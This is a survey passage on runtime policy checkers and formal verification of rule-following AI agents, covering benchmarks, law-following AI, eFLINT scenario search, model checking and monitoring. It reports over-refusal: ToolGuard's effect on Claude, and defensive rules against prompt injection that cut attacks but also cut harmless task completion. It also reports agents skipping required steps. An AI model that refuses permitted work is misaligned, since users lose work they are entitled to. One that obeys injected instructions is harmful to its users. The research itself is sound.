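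*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether an agent followed the right procedure. A language model wrote a set of checks for each task and, separately, a formal model of the procedure. A solver then searched for sequences of tool calls on which the two gave different results, and a program repaired or discarded the faulty tasks. The final set has 285 tasks from six manuals, the longest of which has 16,644 words.

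None of the six models tested came close to full compliance. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required tool call that the agent never made. A checker that reacts only to proposed actions can catch a missing call if a later call depends on it, such as a stock check required before ordering a new monitor. But it will miss a forgotten notification that should have followed the last call, unless it also has a rule for the end of the task. AgentSpec supports such rules.

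*Soteria* (2026) instead checks the whole plan before the agent starts. An automated verifier tests whether each call satisfies its tool's conditions, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every possible run complies with the policy. This can expose a missing step in time for the agent to add it.

### Should AI agents have to obey the law?

Company policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them. The proposal for law-following AI concerns rules that the agent's owner can't waive. O'Keefe and colleagues propose it because people already use computers to commit crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as fraud or defamation), and agents with the same skills could do so too.

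The proposal is still at an early stage, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and LawAI did not attempt to state a consensus in its *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

One objection is that law is too vague for an agent to follow. Cao's results support this objection, since three models interpreted the same short policy differently. Cao compares this to courts that reach opposite conclusions from one text. Statutes are harder still, because a company cannot clarify a statute by adding a sentence.

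In an online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, its author replied that an agent need follow only a defined set of laws. This makes the task smaller, but the chosen laws can still be vague. A better answer is for the agent to refuse plainly unlawful orders, which it can do without knowing how a court would decide borderline ones, and to refer the borderline ones to a person. Cao found no loophole affecting 43 of the 50 airline tasks, although clear cases may be less common in real legal work.

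Another objection is that a law-following agent will refuse too much. ToolGuard's effect on Claude is one example. Palumbo and colleagues found another in a separate experiment, where they added rules to protect an agent from malicious instructions hidden in its data. Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Checkers can avoid over-refusal, however. PolicyGuard had a perfect refusal record in the airline tasks and did not reduce the number of successful actions for any model. Its advantage over ToolGuard came largely from reading the conversation. A builder should therefore measure refused lawful requests as well as violations, and find out whether the checker lacks information before relaxing a rule.

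A commenter in the same online discussion argued that an agent that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway, so the question is whether laws or a utility function better express what people want. The author replied that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it in pursuit of their objectives. Written rules also have a practical advantage, since a regulator can read and amend them.

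Hernandez Delgado finds an analogue in Spanish law for giving agents legal duties without full personhood, so this may not require a new legal category.

A checker can implement only part of the proposal. PolicyGuard, for example, examines tool calls that change data but not what the agent tells the customer. An agent could promise a refund without calling any tool, and under contract law that promise may bind the company.

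### How close a checker comes to a normative advisor

Most of these checkers decide whether a call goes ahead instead of advising the agent and leaving the choice to it. Most also record what has happened but not which duties the agent has yet to fulfil.

AgenticRei, presented in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026), is the closest of these systems to a normative advisor. Besides permissions and prohibitions, it supports obligations, waivers of obligations and priorities between rules. In one example, an agent may install software but must then notify the head of security. The checker allows the installation and adds the duty to notify to the result that the agent receives. It also registers a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it.

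AgenticRei handles part of qualification with an ontology, a formal list of categories and subcategories. If the ontology classifies treatment plans as protected health information, a ban on reading such information automatically covers them. Another component still has to identify a given document as a treatment plan.

| System | What it keeps between actions | Duties | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
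| AgentSpec | The run so far | Can trigger a fixed action | Test functions written in code |
| ShieldAgent | The history of actions | Temporal rules, checked when the agent acts | Models and tools assign true or false |
| PolicyGuard | The conversation | Names a missing step when it blocks a call | A language model judges |
| FORGE | A graph of events | Conditions for later calls | Logic rules and optional classifiers |
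| AgenticRei | Open duties with deadlines | Reported, tracked and waived | An ontology |

AgenticRei's record still covers less than an advisor's institutional state. In the published examples, duties arise from the agent's own permitted actions, whereas an advisor also learns of other people's acts, such as a seller's delivery that makes payment due. Joshi and colleagues leave open what should count as proof that an agent has fulfilled a duty.

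The evidence for AgenticRei consists of a prototype and worked examples. Decisions took less than 10 milliseconds, but there are no violation rates or counts of wrongly blocked actions. One example is meant to require the treasury's approval for large payments only, but the sole payment permission in the printed policy requires approval for every payment. Since the system blocks whatever the policy does not permit, it would also block small payments that lack approval.

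A builder who needs a full institutional state could replace the checker with an eFLINT advisor. A language model would identify legally relevant events in each message, such as a customer's acceptance of an offer. The advisor would then update the duties and send them to the agent, and a gate would block calls that breach a prohibition. The original eFLINT interpreter takes 0.4 seconds per statement, which would be tolerable here because an airline task in Palumbo and colleagues' tests took over a minute. The main risk would be that the language model misidentifies events. If it mistook a customer's remark for an acceptance, the advisor would record duties that do not exist.

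## Verifying the rules and the agents

An advisor's rules may contradict one another, the agent's program may ignore a duty that the advisor has reported, and agents that each work correctly may still block one another. A reviewer should begin with the rules, because a proof that an agent obeys faulty rules is of little use. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines verification as showing that a system conforms to its specified requirements. By that definition, a verified system can still break the law if its requirements are wrong.

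### Faults in the rules themselves

A reviewer can look for three kinds of fault before there is any agent to test:

- One rule requires what another forbids. eFLINT has no explicit prohibitions, so there the fault appears as an open duty that no available act can end.
- A rule never changes the outcome. The least-harm test in the drone's program was redundant in this way. Redundancy does no damage by itself, but it often means that the coder wanted the rule to do something else.
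- A duty falls due before its holder has had a chance to fulfil it.

Such faults are hard to spot in rules with time limits. Several research tools look for them in what their developers call SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule names a trigger and a response, often with a time limit and with exceptions introduced by "unless". Take three invented rules for a care robot:

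1. When the resident falls, call for help within 2 minutes.
2. When the resident asks for privacy, do not call anyone for 30 minutes.
3. When the resident falls, call for help within 5 minutes.

Rule 3 is redundant, because a robot that obeys rule 1 also obeys rule 3. Rules 1 and 2 conflict only in certain sequences of events, such as when the resident asks for privacy and falls ten minutes later. Someone reading the list could easily miss this conflict, since neither rule mentions the other's trigger. A SLEEC tool translates the rules into logic, searches for such a sequence and shows it to the people who wrote the rules, who can then decide whether a fall should end the period of privacy. Developers have tried such tools on requirements for care robots and firefighting drones.

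### Searching for bad scenarios in eFLINT

The original eFLINT interpreter checks only the scenarios that a programmer writes. *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) translates eFLINT into input for the solver Clingo, which can also search for scenarios by itself.

Clingo computes stable models. A stable model is a set of facts that satisfies every rule and contains no fact without a rule to support it. The translation turns each clause of the specification into a rule about an arbitrary state. A further rule carries facts forward, so that an offer made in one step remains open until a later step removes it. To start a search, the reviewer sets a maximum number of steps and adds lines such as these:

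```
1 { choose(A,S) : permitted(A,S) } 1 :- step(S).
breach :- violated(D,S).
:- not breach.
```

The first line makes the solver choose exactly one permitted action per step. The second defines a breach as the violation of any duty in any state. The third discards every scenario without a breach. Each stable model that remains is a scenario in which everyone took only permitted actions but somebody still violated a duty.

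Esterhuyse and colleagues ran this query on a rule that anyone who accesses a dataset must notify its controller within ten time steps. The solver found no breaches, even with up to 1,000 states allowed, because no act in the model moved the clock and so no deadline could pass. Once they tied the clock to the number of states, the solver found breaches, such as one in which Dan accesses X-rays and has still not notified their controller, Amy, at time 11.

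More seriously, an empty result can also mean that the specification contradicts itself. A contradictory specification has no stable models, so every search for a breach comes back empty and the rules appear correct. A reviewer should therefore first run the solver without the third line and confirm that it finds ordinary scenarios. It also helps to plant a fault and check that the search finds it.

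#### The query by hand

The bicycle sale is small enough to search by hand. Suppose it lasts four steps, and Ben's payment is overdue if he accepted the offer and has not paid by the end of the fourth step. The four possible acts are that Ann offers, Ben accepts, Ann delivers, and Ben pays. Each can happen at most once, and delivery and payment can come in either order after acceptance.

If something must happen in every step, there are only two scenarios. Either Ben pays in the fourth step, or he pays in the third and receives the bicycle in the fourth. Neither contains a breach, so the contract would pass this search.

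People can also do nothing, however. If the reviewer adds waiting as a permitted choice, the number of scenarios rises to 21, and Ben's payment is overdue in 10 of them:

| What happens | Scenarios | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ben accepts, and at least one later step passes in which nobody acts | 5 | Ben could have paid and did not |
| Ben accepts in step 3, and Ann delivers in step 4 | 2 | The model allows only one act per step |
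| Ben accepts in step 4 | 3 | The payment is overdue as soon as Ben owes it |

The five scenarios in the first row are ordinary defaults, which any contract with a payment deadline allows. The next two are artifacts of the model, since in reality Ben can pay while Ann is delivering. Only the last three reveal a fault in the contract. The deadline is a fixed date, and the contract lets Ben accept on that date. The drafter could instead count the deadline from acceptance, for example by giving Ben two steps to pay.

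With that change, the search needs more than four steps. If Ben accepts in step 3, his deadline comes at the end of step 5, so a four-step search would miss the default. The reviewer has to choose a search length that covers the latest possible deadline.

#### The administrator who kept control

The old interpreter's trouble with "not" could also produce a wrong answer. In an example rule from Esterhuyse and colleagues, an administrator controls any dataset that has no other controller. The X-rays are first registered, which puts them under the administrator's control, and then Amy becomes their controller. The administrator should then lose control, but in the old interpreter he kept it. When Bob accessed the X-rays, the interpreter gave him duties to notify both Amy and the administrator. If he had notified only Amy, it would eventually have reported a breach of the duty to notify the administrator,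 which he should not have had.

The old interpreter evaluates clauses in an order that depends partly on their names, so renaming the type `user` to `agent` changed the answer. It can check that a dataset has no controller, record the administrator on that basis, and then add a controller without repeating the check. A lawyer reading the rule would have found nothing wrong with it. The new version of the interpreter accepts a result only if the condition is still true after all the facts have been added.

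Esterhuyse and colleagues compared the two interpreters on 108 pairs of specifications and scenarios. As they had expected, the results differed only where a conclusion depended on the absence of a fact. Statutes contain many rules that depend on an absent fact, because every "unless" introduces one. Esterhuyse and colleagues have so far evaluated only the checking of given scenarios, not the search for new ones, so it is unclear how well the search works on a large statute.

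### Model checking the agent's program

Correct rules do not help if the agent ignores them, so the agent must be verified too. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) verifies BDI agents by executing the agent's own code and exploring every path that the execution could take. Model checkers usually work on a simplified model of the program instead, and an error in the model can hide an error in the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF's checking happens before the agent goes into service, so it does not slow the agent down.

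A reviewer writes the properties in linear temporal logic with extra operators for the agent's state of mind. B*p* means that the agent believes *p*. For the buyer described earlier, a useful property would be

G(B *duty-to-pay* → F B *paid*).

A model checker can test whether Ben, whenever he believes that he has a duty to pay, eventually believes that he has paid. Mohajeri Parizi's script would fail this test because it contains no plan for a buyer who has run out of money. The model checker would return the run in which Ben runs out of money.

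AJPF works with agent languages, such as Gwendolen, whose interpreters use a particular toolkit. A builder who uses ASC2 would first have to write an interpreter for it with that toolkit or rewrite the agent in a supported language.

#### An aircraft with no good options

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally follows the rules of the air. If its ordinary plans fail, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which lists the ethical or legal concerns each plan could violate. Concerns are ranked, with higher ranks for more serious violations. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank and uses the remaining violations to break ties.

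In the test scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | The rule to stay above 500 feet (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

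The agent tries them in this order. The model checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so each plan could either succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. The one for collisions with aircraft is

G(B *risks-collision* → B *others-risk-collision*).

If the chosen plan risks a collision with an aircraft, so does every other plan the agent has not yet tried. If it risks something less serious, each of those other plans must risk the same thing or something more serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

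The four properties do not quite guarantee the best choice. Suppose turning left has failed, and the agent makes an emergency landing when it could have returned to base. All four properties still hold because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, even though the landing also puts two other concerns at risk. Dennis and colleagues note that a reviewer can add similar properties to close the gap. They call the work preliminary and leave open how the method scales.

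A proof of this kind assumes that the policy itself is correct, as a second scenario in the same paper shows. The aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. In the paper's text, hitting the manned aircraft is the most serious violation, so the agent turns left. But the printed program has the ranks in reverse order. An agent with that policy would head for the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had obeyed its policy. The printed policy for the head-on scenario, which is the one that Dennis and colleagues verified, has the right order.

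Dennis, Fisher and colleagues later described their guarantee about the agent, in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), as holding "to the best of its beliefs". If a sensor misses the member of staff, or the planner does not report that a plan endangers people, someone can be hurt even though the proof is still valid. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no hand-written plans to check in this way, and the guarantees for learned policies described earlier depend on successful training.

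#### A true theorem and a person in a hole

A correct proof can also reassure people more than it should. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) models a robot that can stop people from walking into a hole by getting in their way. The simulated world is a 5-by-5 grid with a robot, two people and a hole in the middle. At each step, each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

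AJPF confirmed that the robot always reaches its destination. It could not confirm that nobody falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a person. So Dennis and colleagues proved a weaker property for each person: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, the person does not fall.

They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The first person never falls, but the second falls with a probability of 0.71875. The robot first moves to a far corner because that is the safe square closest to its destination, and from there it has no safe path to the second person. The proven property does not cover cases where no safe path exists, and the robot's own choice of route caused this one. For a legal rule with a condition, such as a duty to help where help is possible, a reviewer should also calculate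 how often the condition is false and check whether the agent's earlier choices made it false.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the robot's ethical component without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. The model checker proved that the component picks an action that drops a person into the hole only if all the other actions would too. This holds in any environment if the component's predictions are right. The component looks only one action ahead, so the robot can still reach a situation where it has no good choices.

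#### Rules that users can change

Verification is harder when values depend on circumstances. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues describe a smart home that controls the lights and can evacuate the residents. The default values are 50 for the residents' safety, 10 for being able to see, and −1 for using electricity. At night, being able to see has no value, and waking the residents has a negative value.

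The residents can define such contexts themselves, possibly while the system is running. Someone who wants to save electricity during a holiday might set the value of safety to zero by mistake. In the architecture Dennis and colleagues propose, a model checker can test every context against the values that must never change, for example that the system may always evacuate people from a fire. A normative advisor whose rules change at run time needs the same protection, so each amendment should trigger the old checks before it takes effect.

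### Checking a group of agents

If Ben will pay only after delivery and Ann will deliver only after payment, the sale never happens, even though both programs may be faultless. Linear temporal logic cannot express what agents can do together because it describes one sequence of states at a time.

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes a tree of possible futures. It puts one of two letters in front of each temporal operator. A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". The formula

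AG(*duty-to-pay* → E(¬*overdue* U *paid*))

means that in every state that the group can reach, if there is a duty to pay, at least one future leads to payment before the deadline. This is the test for duties that nobody can meet. It fails for the four-step sale, because Ben's payment is already overdue when he accepts in the last step. If the deadline runs for two steps from acceptance, the formula is true.

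The existence of such a future may depend on someone else's goodwill. Suppose the contract allows Ben to pay only after Ann has sent an invoice. The CTL formula is true, since Ann might send the invoice in time. But Ann could also withhold it and put Ben in breach. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express the difference. ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩ means that the agents in group *C* have a strategy that works whatever the others do. In a state in which Ben owes the money and has no invoice,

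⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩(¬*overdue* U *paid*)

is false, but the same formula with ⟨⟨Ann, Ben⟩⟩ is true. A fair contract should pass the stricter test, or else the deadline should run from the invoice. Basic ATL assumes that every agent sees the whole state. That is unrealistic for the data marketplace described earlier, where Alice cannot see whether Bob has sent the data.

#### Norms that have to change

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that some goals are out of reach for any fixed set of norms. In their example, a producer makes one item per round and two customers keep ordering it. The designer has two goals:

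- AG(*ordered* → EF *served*): it is always possible that a waiting customer will be served.
- AG(*ordered* → AF *served*): it is certain that a waiting customer will be served.

A norm against serving the first customer when both are waiting can leave that customer without the item for ever, which defeats both goals. The opposite norm does the same to the second customer. With no norm, each customer might be served, but the producer can favour one of them in every round, so the second goal fails. A rule that the customers take turns achieves both goals. This rule forbids different acts in different rounds, even though the customers and the producer are in the same situation each time, so the norms need a state of their own to record whose turn it is.

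The extra power of changing norms makes good ones harder to find. Huang and colleagues study norm synthesis, the problem of deciding whether any set of norms would achieve a given goal. The problem is NP-complete for fixed norms, but they proved that it is EXPTIME-complete for changing norms, which rules out a fast general method. The number of states that changing norms need can also grow exponentially.

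Checking existing norms is much easier than generating them automatically. The time needed to check a CTL formula is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. The obstacle is the size of the model, because 20 independent true-or-false facts give more than a million states. For most projects, it makes sense for people to propose the norms and a program to check them.

Huang and colleagues also ask whether a newcomer to the group can work out the current norms by taking part. A program can quickly decide whether a newcomer will succeed no matter how it behaves. Deciding whether a newcomer could succeed by choosing its actions well is PSPACE-complete, as hard as dominance queries over general CP-nets. An open marketplace can avoid the problem by publishing its norms in a form that newcomers can load into an advisor.

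#### Agents that break the norms

In the model used by Huang and colleagues, forbidden acts do not occur, so the results hold only if everybody complies. In *Desen*, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019) include breaches in their model. Their example comes from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data. A hospital's software can stop a physician from opening a patient's record without consent. Once the physician has read the record, though, no software can stop them from talking about it, so the hospital has to rely on a norm that the physician may break.

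Every norm in Desen names an accountable party and passes through stages. A physician's commitment to operate in an emergency is conditional until an emergency occurs, then becomes active, and ends as either satisfied or violated. The program NuSMV checks whether the stakeholders' requirements, written in CTL, hold for every way the norms can progress. One such requirement is that an emergency patient's family can always find out how the patient is. Physicians ordinarily need the patient's consent to inform the family, and an unconscious patient cannot give it. The requirement would therefore fail without an exception, which HIPAA provides by waiving the consent rule in national emergencies.

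When a requirement fails, Kafalı and colleagues offer the designer standard repairs, such as replacing a norm with a technical barrier or the reverse. In a study with human participants, these repairs helped people who had little experience with norms or modelling. It is harder to prove that a requirement holds even when agents break the norms, but only such a proof is useful for a marketplace whose members write their own agents.

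### Testing

Mohajeri Parizi relies on tests for ASC2 as a complement to proofs, because model checking is complex and slow to set up and may not be feasible for a large group of agents with unpredictable behaviour. ASC2's conditional preference rules are also hard to check in advance. Testing was practical because the agents were part of a data-sharing system whose other components colleagues were building at the same time, and ordinary testing tools can recheck the whole system after every change.

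There are also serious objections to testing BDI agents. The thesis cites studies which found that covering every path through an agent's goals and plans takes an unmanageable number of tests. Even the weaker standard of using each link between a goal and a plan at least once takes too many. Mohajeri Parizi accepts these results but argues that a few well-chosen tests are still worth having.

The demonstration is a ring of worker agents that pass tokens to their neighbours. The tests fall into two groups:

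- Tests of a single worker replace all the other agents with stand-ins that record its messages. They check, for example, that worker 1 regards worker 2 as its neighbour and that it reports a failure when the number of workers is −1.
- A test of the whole system starts 100 workers with 50 tokens, each of which has to be passed on four times. It expects 250 token messages and 50 completion messages within 10 seconds.

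All the tests passed. The tests of the single worker executed between 80% and 94% of the statements in each part of its program.

A faulty program that made worker 2 the neighbour of every worker could pass them too. Worker 1 would still give the right answers, and worker 2 would send all further tokens to itself. The number of messages would be the same, although 99 of the 100 workers would never receive a token from another worker. Testing one more worker would reveal the mistake, just as a second test value would have revealed the coding slip in the drone's program.

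Tests for a normative agent should focus on cases where the record may not match the facts. For the buyer, these include a parcel from a courier, an electronic book that arrives before the advisor's message, a lost acknowledgement and an empty account. A stand-in for the advisor can send the agent duties that rarely arise in practice. After each change in the law, the team should rerun the old scenarios and have a lawyer review every changed outcome.

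### Monitoring while the system runs

A monitor checks only the run that takes place. It needs no model of the environment or list of test cases, but it usually detects breaches only after they happen.

Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, combine a monitor written in the language 2OPL with BDI agents that decide for themselves whether to comply. The monitor repeats four steps:

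1. It observes the agents' actions and updates the facts.
2. It activates every norm whose condition has become true and informs the agent concerned.
3. It checks whether any deadline has passed with its obligation unfulfilled, and whether any prohibited situation has occurred.
4. It applies the sanction for each breach.

The test case is a game played partly in real streets, in which a truck loses 500 points for entering a forbidden area. The monitor and the agents communicate through a shared store of facts, and other programs, such as the game's server, can also add facts to it. The record therefore depends less on the agents' own reports than a personal advisor's record does.

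The agents drop any plan that would miss its deadline. Dybalova and colleagues argue that continuing would be irrational because the sanction is already certain. This works in a game, but a buyer who misses a payment deadline still owes the money. Anyone using this framework for contracts has to add a norm that creates a new obligation after the breach.

A normative advisor is a kind of monitor, and its log can inform the other methods. A breach the builder did not expect should become a test case, and the reviewer should ask why the scenario search did not find it. If the cause was an event missing from the model, the next search should include it.

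### Wrong interpretations and wrong facts

Suppose a contract requires Ann to deliver a bicycle to Ben by Friday. The coder takes "deliver" to mean handing the bicycle to a courier, but a court would say that it has to reach Ben. The encoded rules are consistent, the agents obey them, and the monitor reports that Ann has complied. The formal checks cannot reveal the mistake because they all start from the encoding. As with Bae's rules for Korean companies, the mistake can be found only by comparing the encoding with an independent source.

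False facts cause a similar problem. If the courier marks a lost parcel as delivered, the interpreter follows the rules correctly but ends Ann's duty based on a delivery that never happened. As with payments, a shared advisor should accept such a report only from the recipient, here Ben.

| Method | What it covers | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario search in eFLINT | Every scenario up to a chosen length | The model includes time and the option of doing nothing | Longer scenarios, a misread law, false reports of events |
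| SLEEC tools | Conflicts and redundancy between timed rules | The rules name every relevant event | Rules that nobody wrote, a misread law, faulty detection of triggers |
| Model checking of the agent's program | Every run of the code in a modelled environment | The agent's beliefs and the labels on its plans are correct | A policy with the wrong priorities, false beliefs |
| CTL and ATL | Everything the modelled agents can do together | The model includes breaches and the limits of what each agent can see | Agents and events outside the model, a misread law, false reports |
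| Testing | The real code in selected cases | The tester knows the right result | Untested cases, a misreading shared by coder and tester, false facts that no test simulates |
| Run-time monitoring | The run that actually takes place | Somebody reports every relevant event truthfully | Breaches that have not happened yet, a misread law, missing or false reports |
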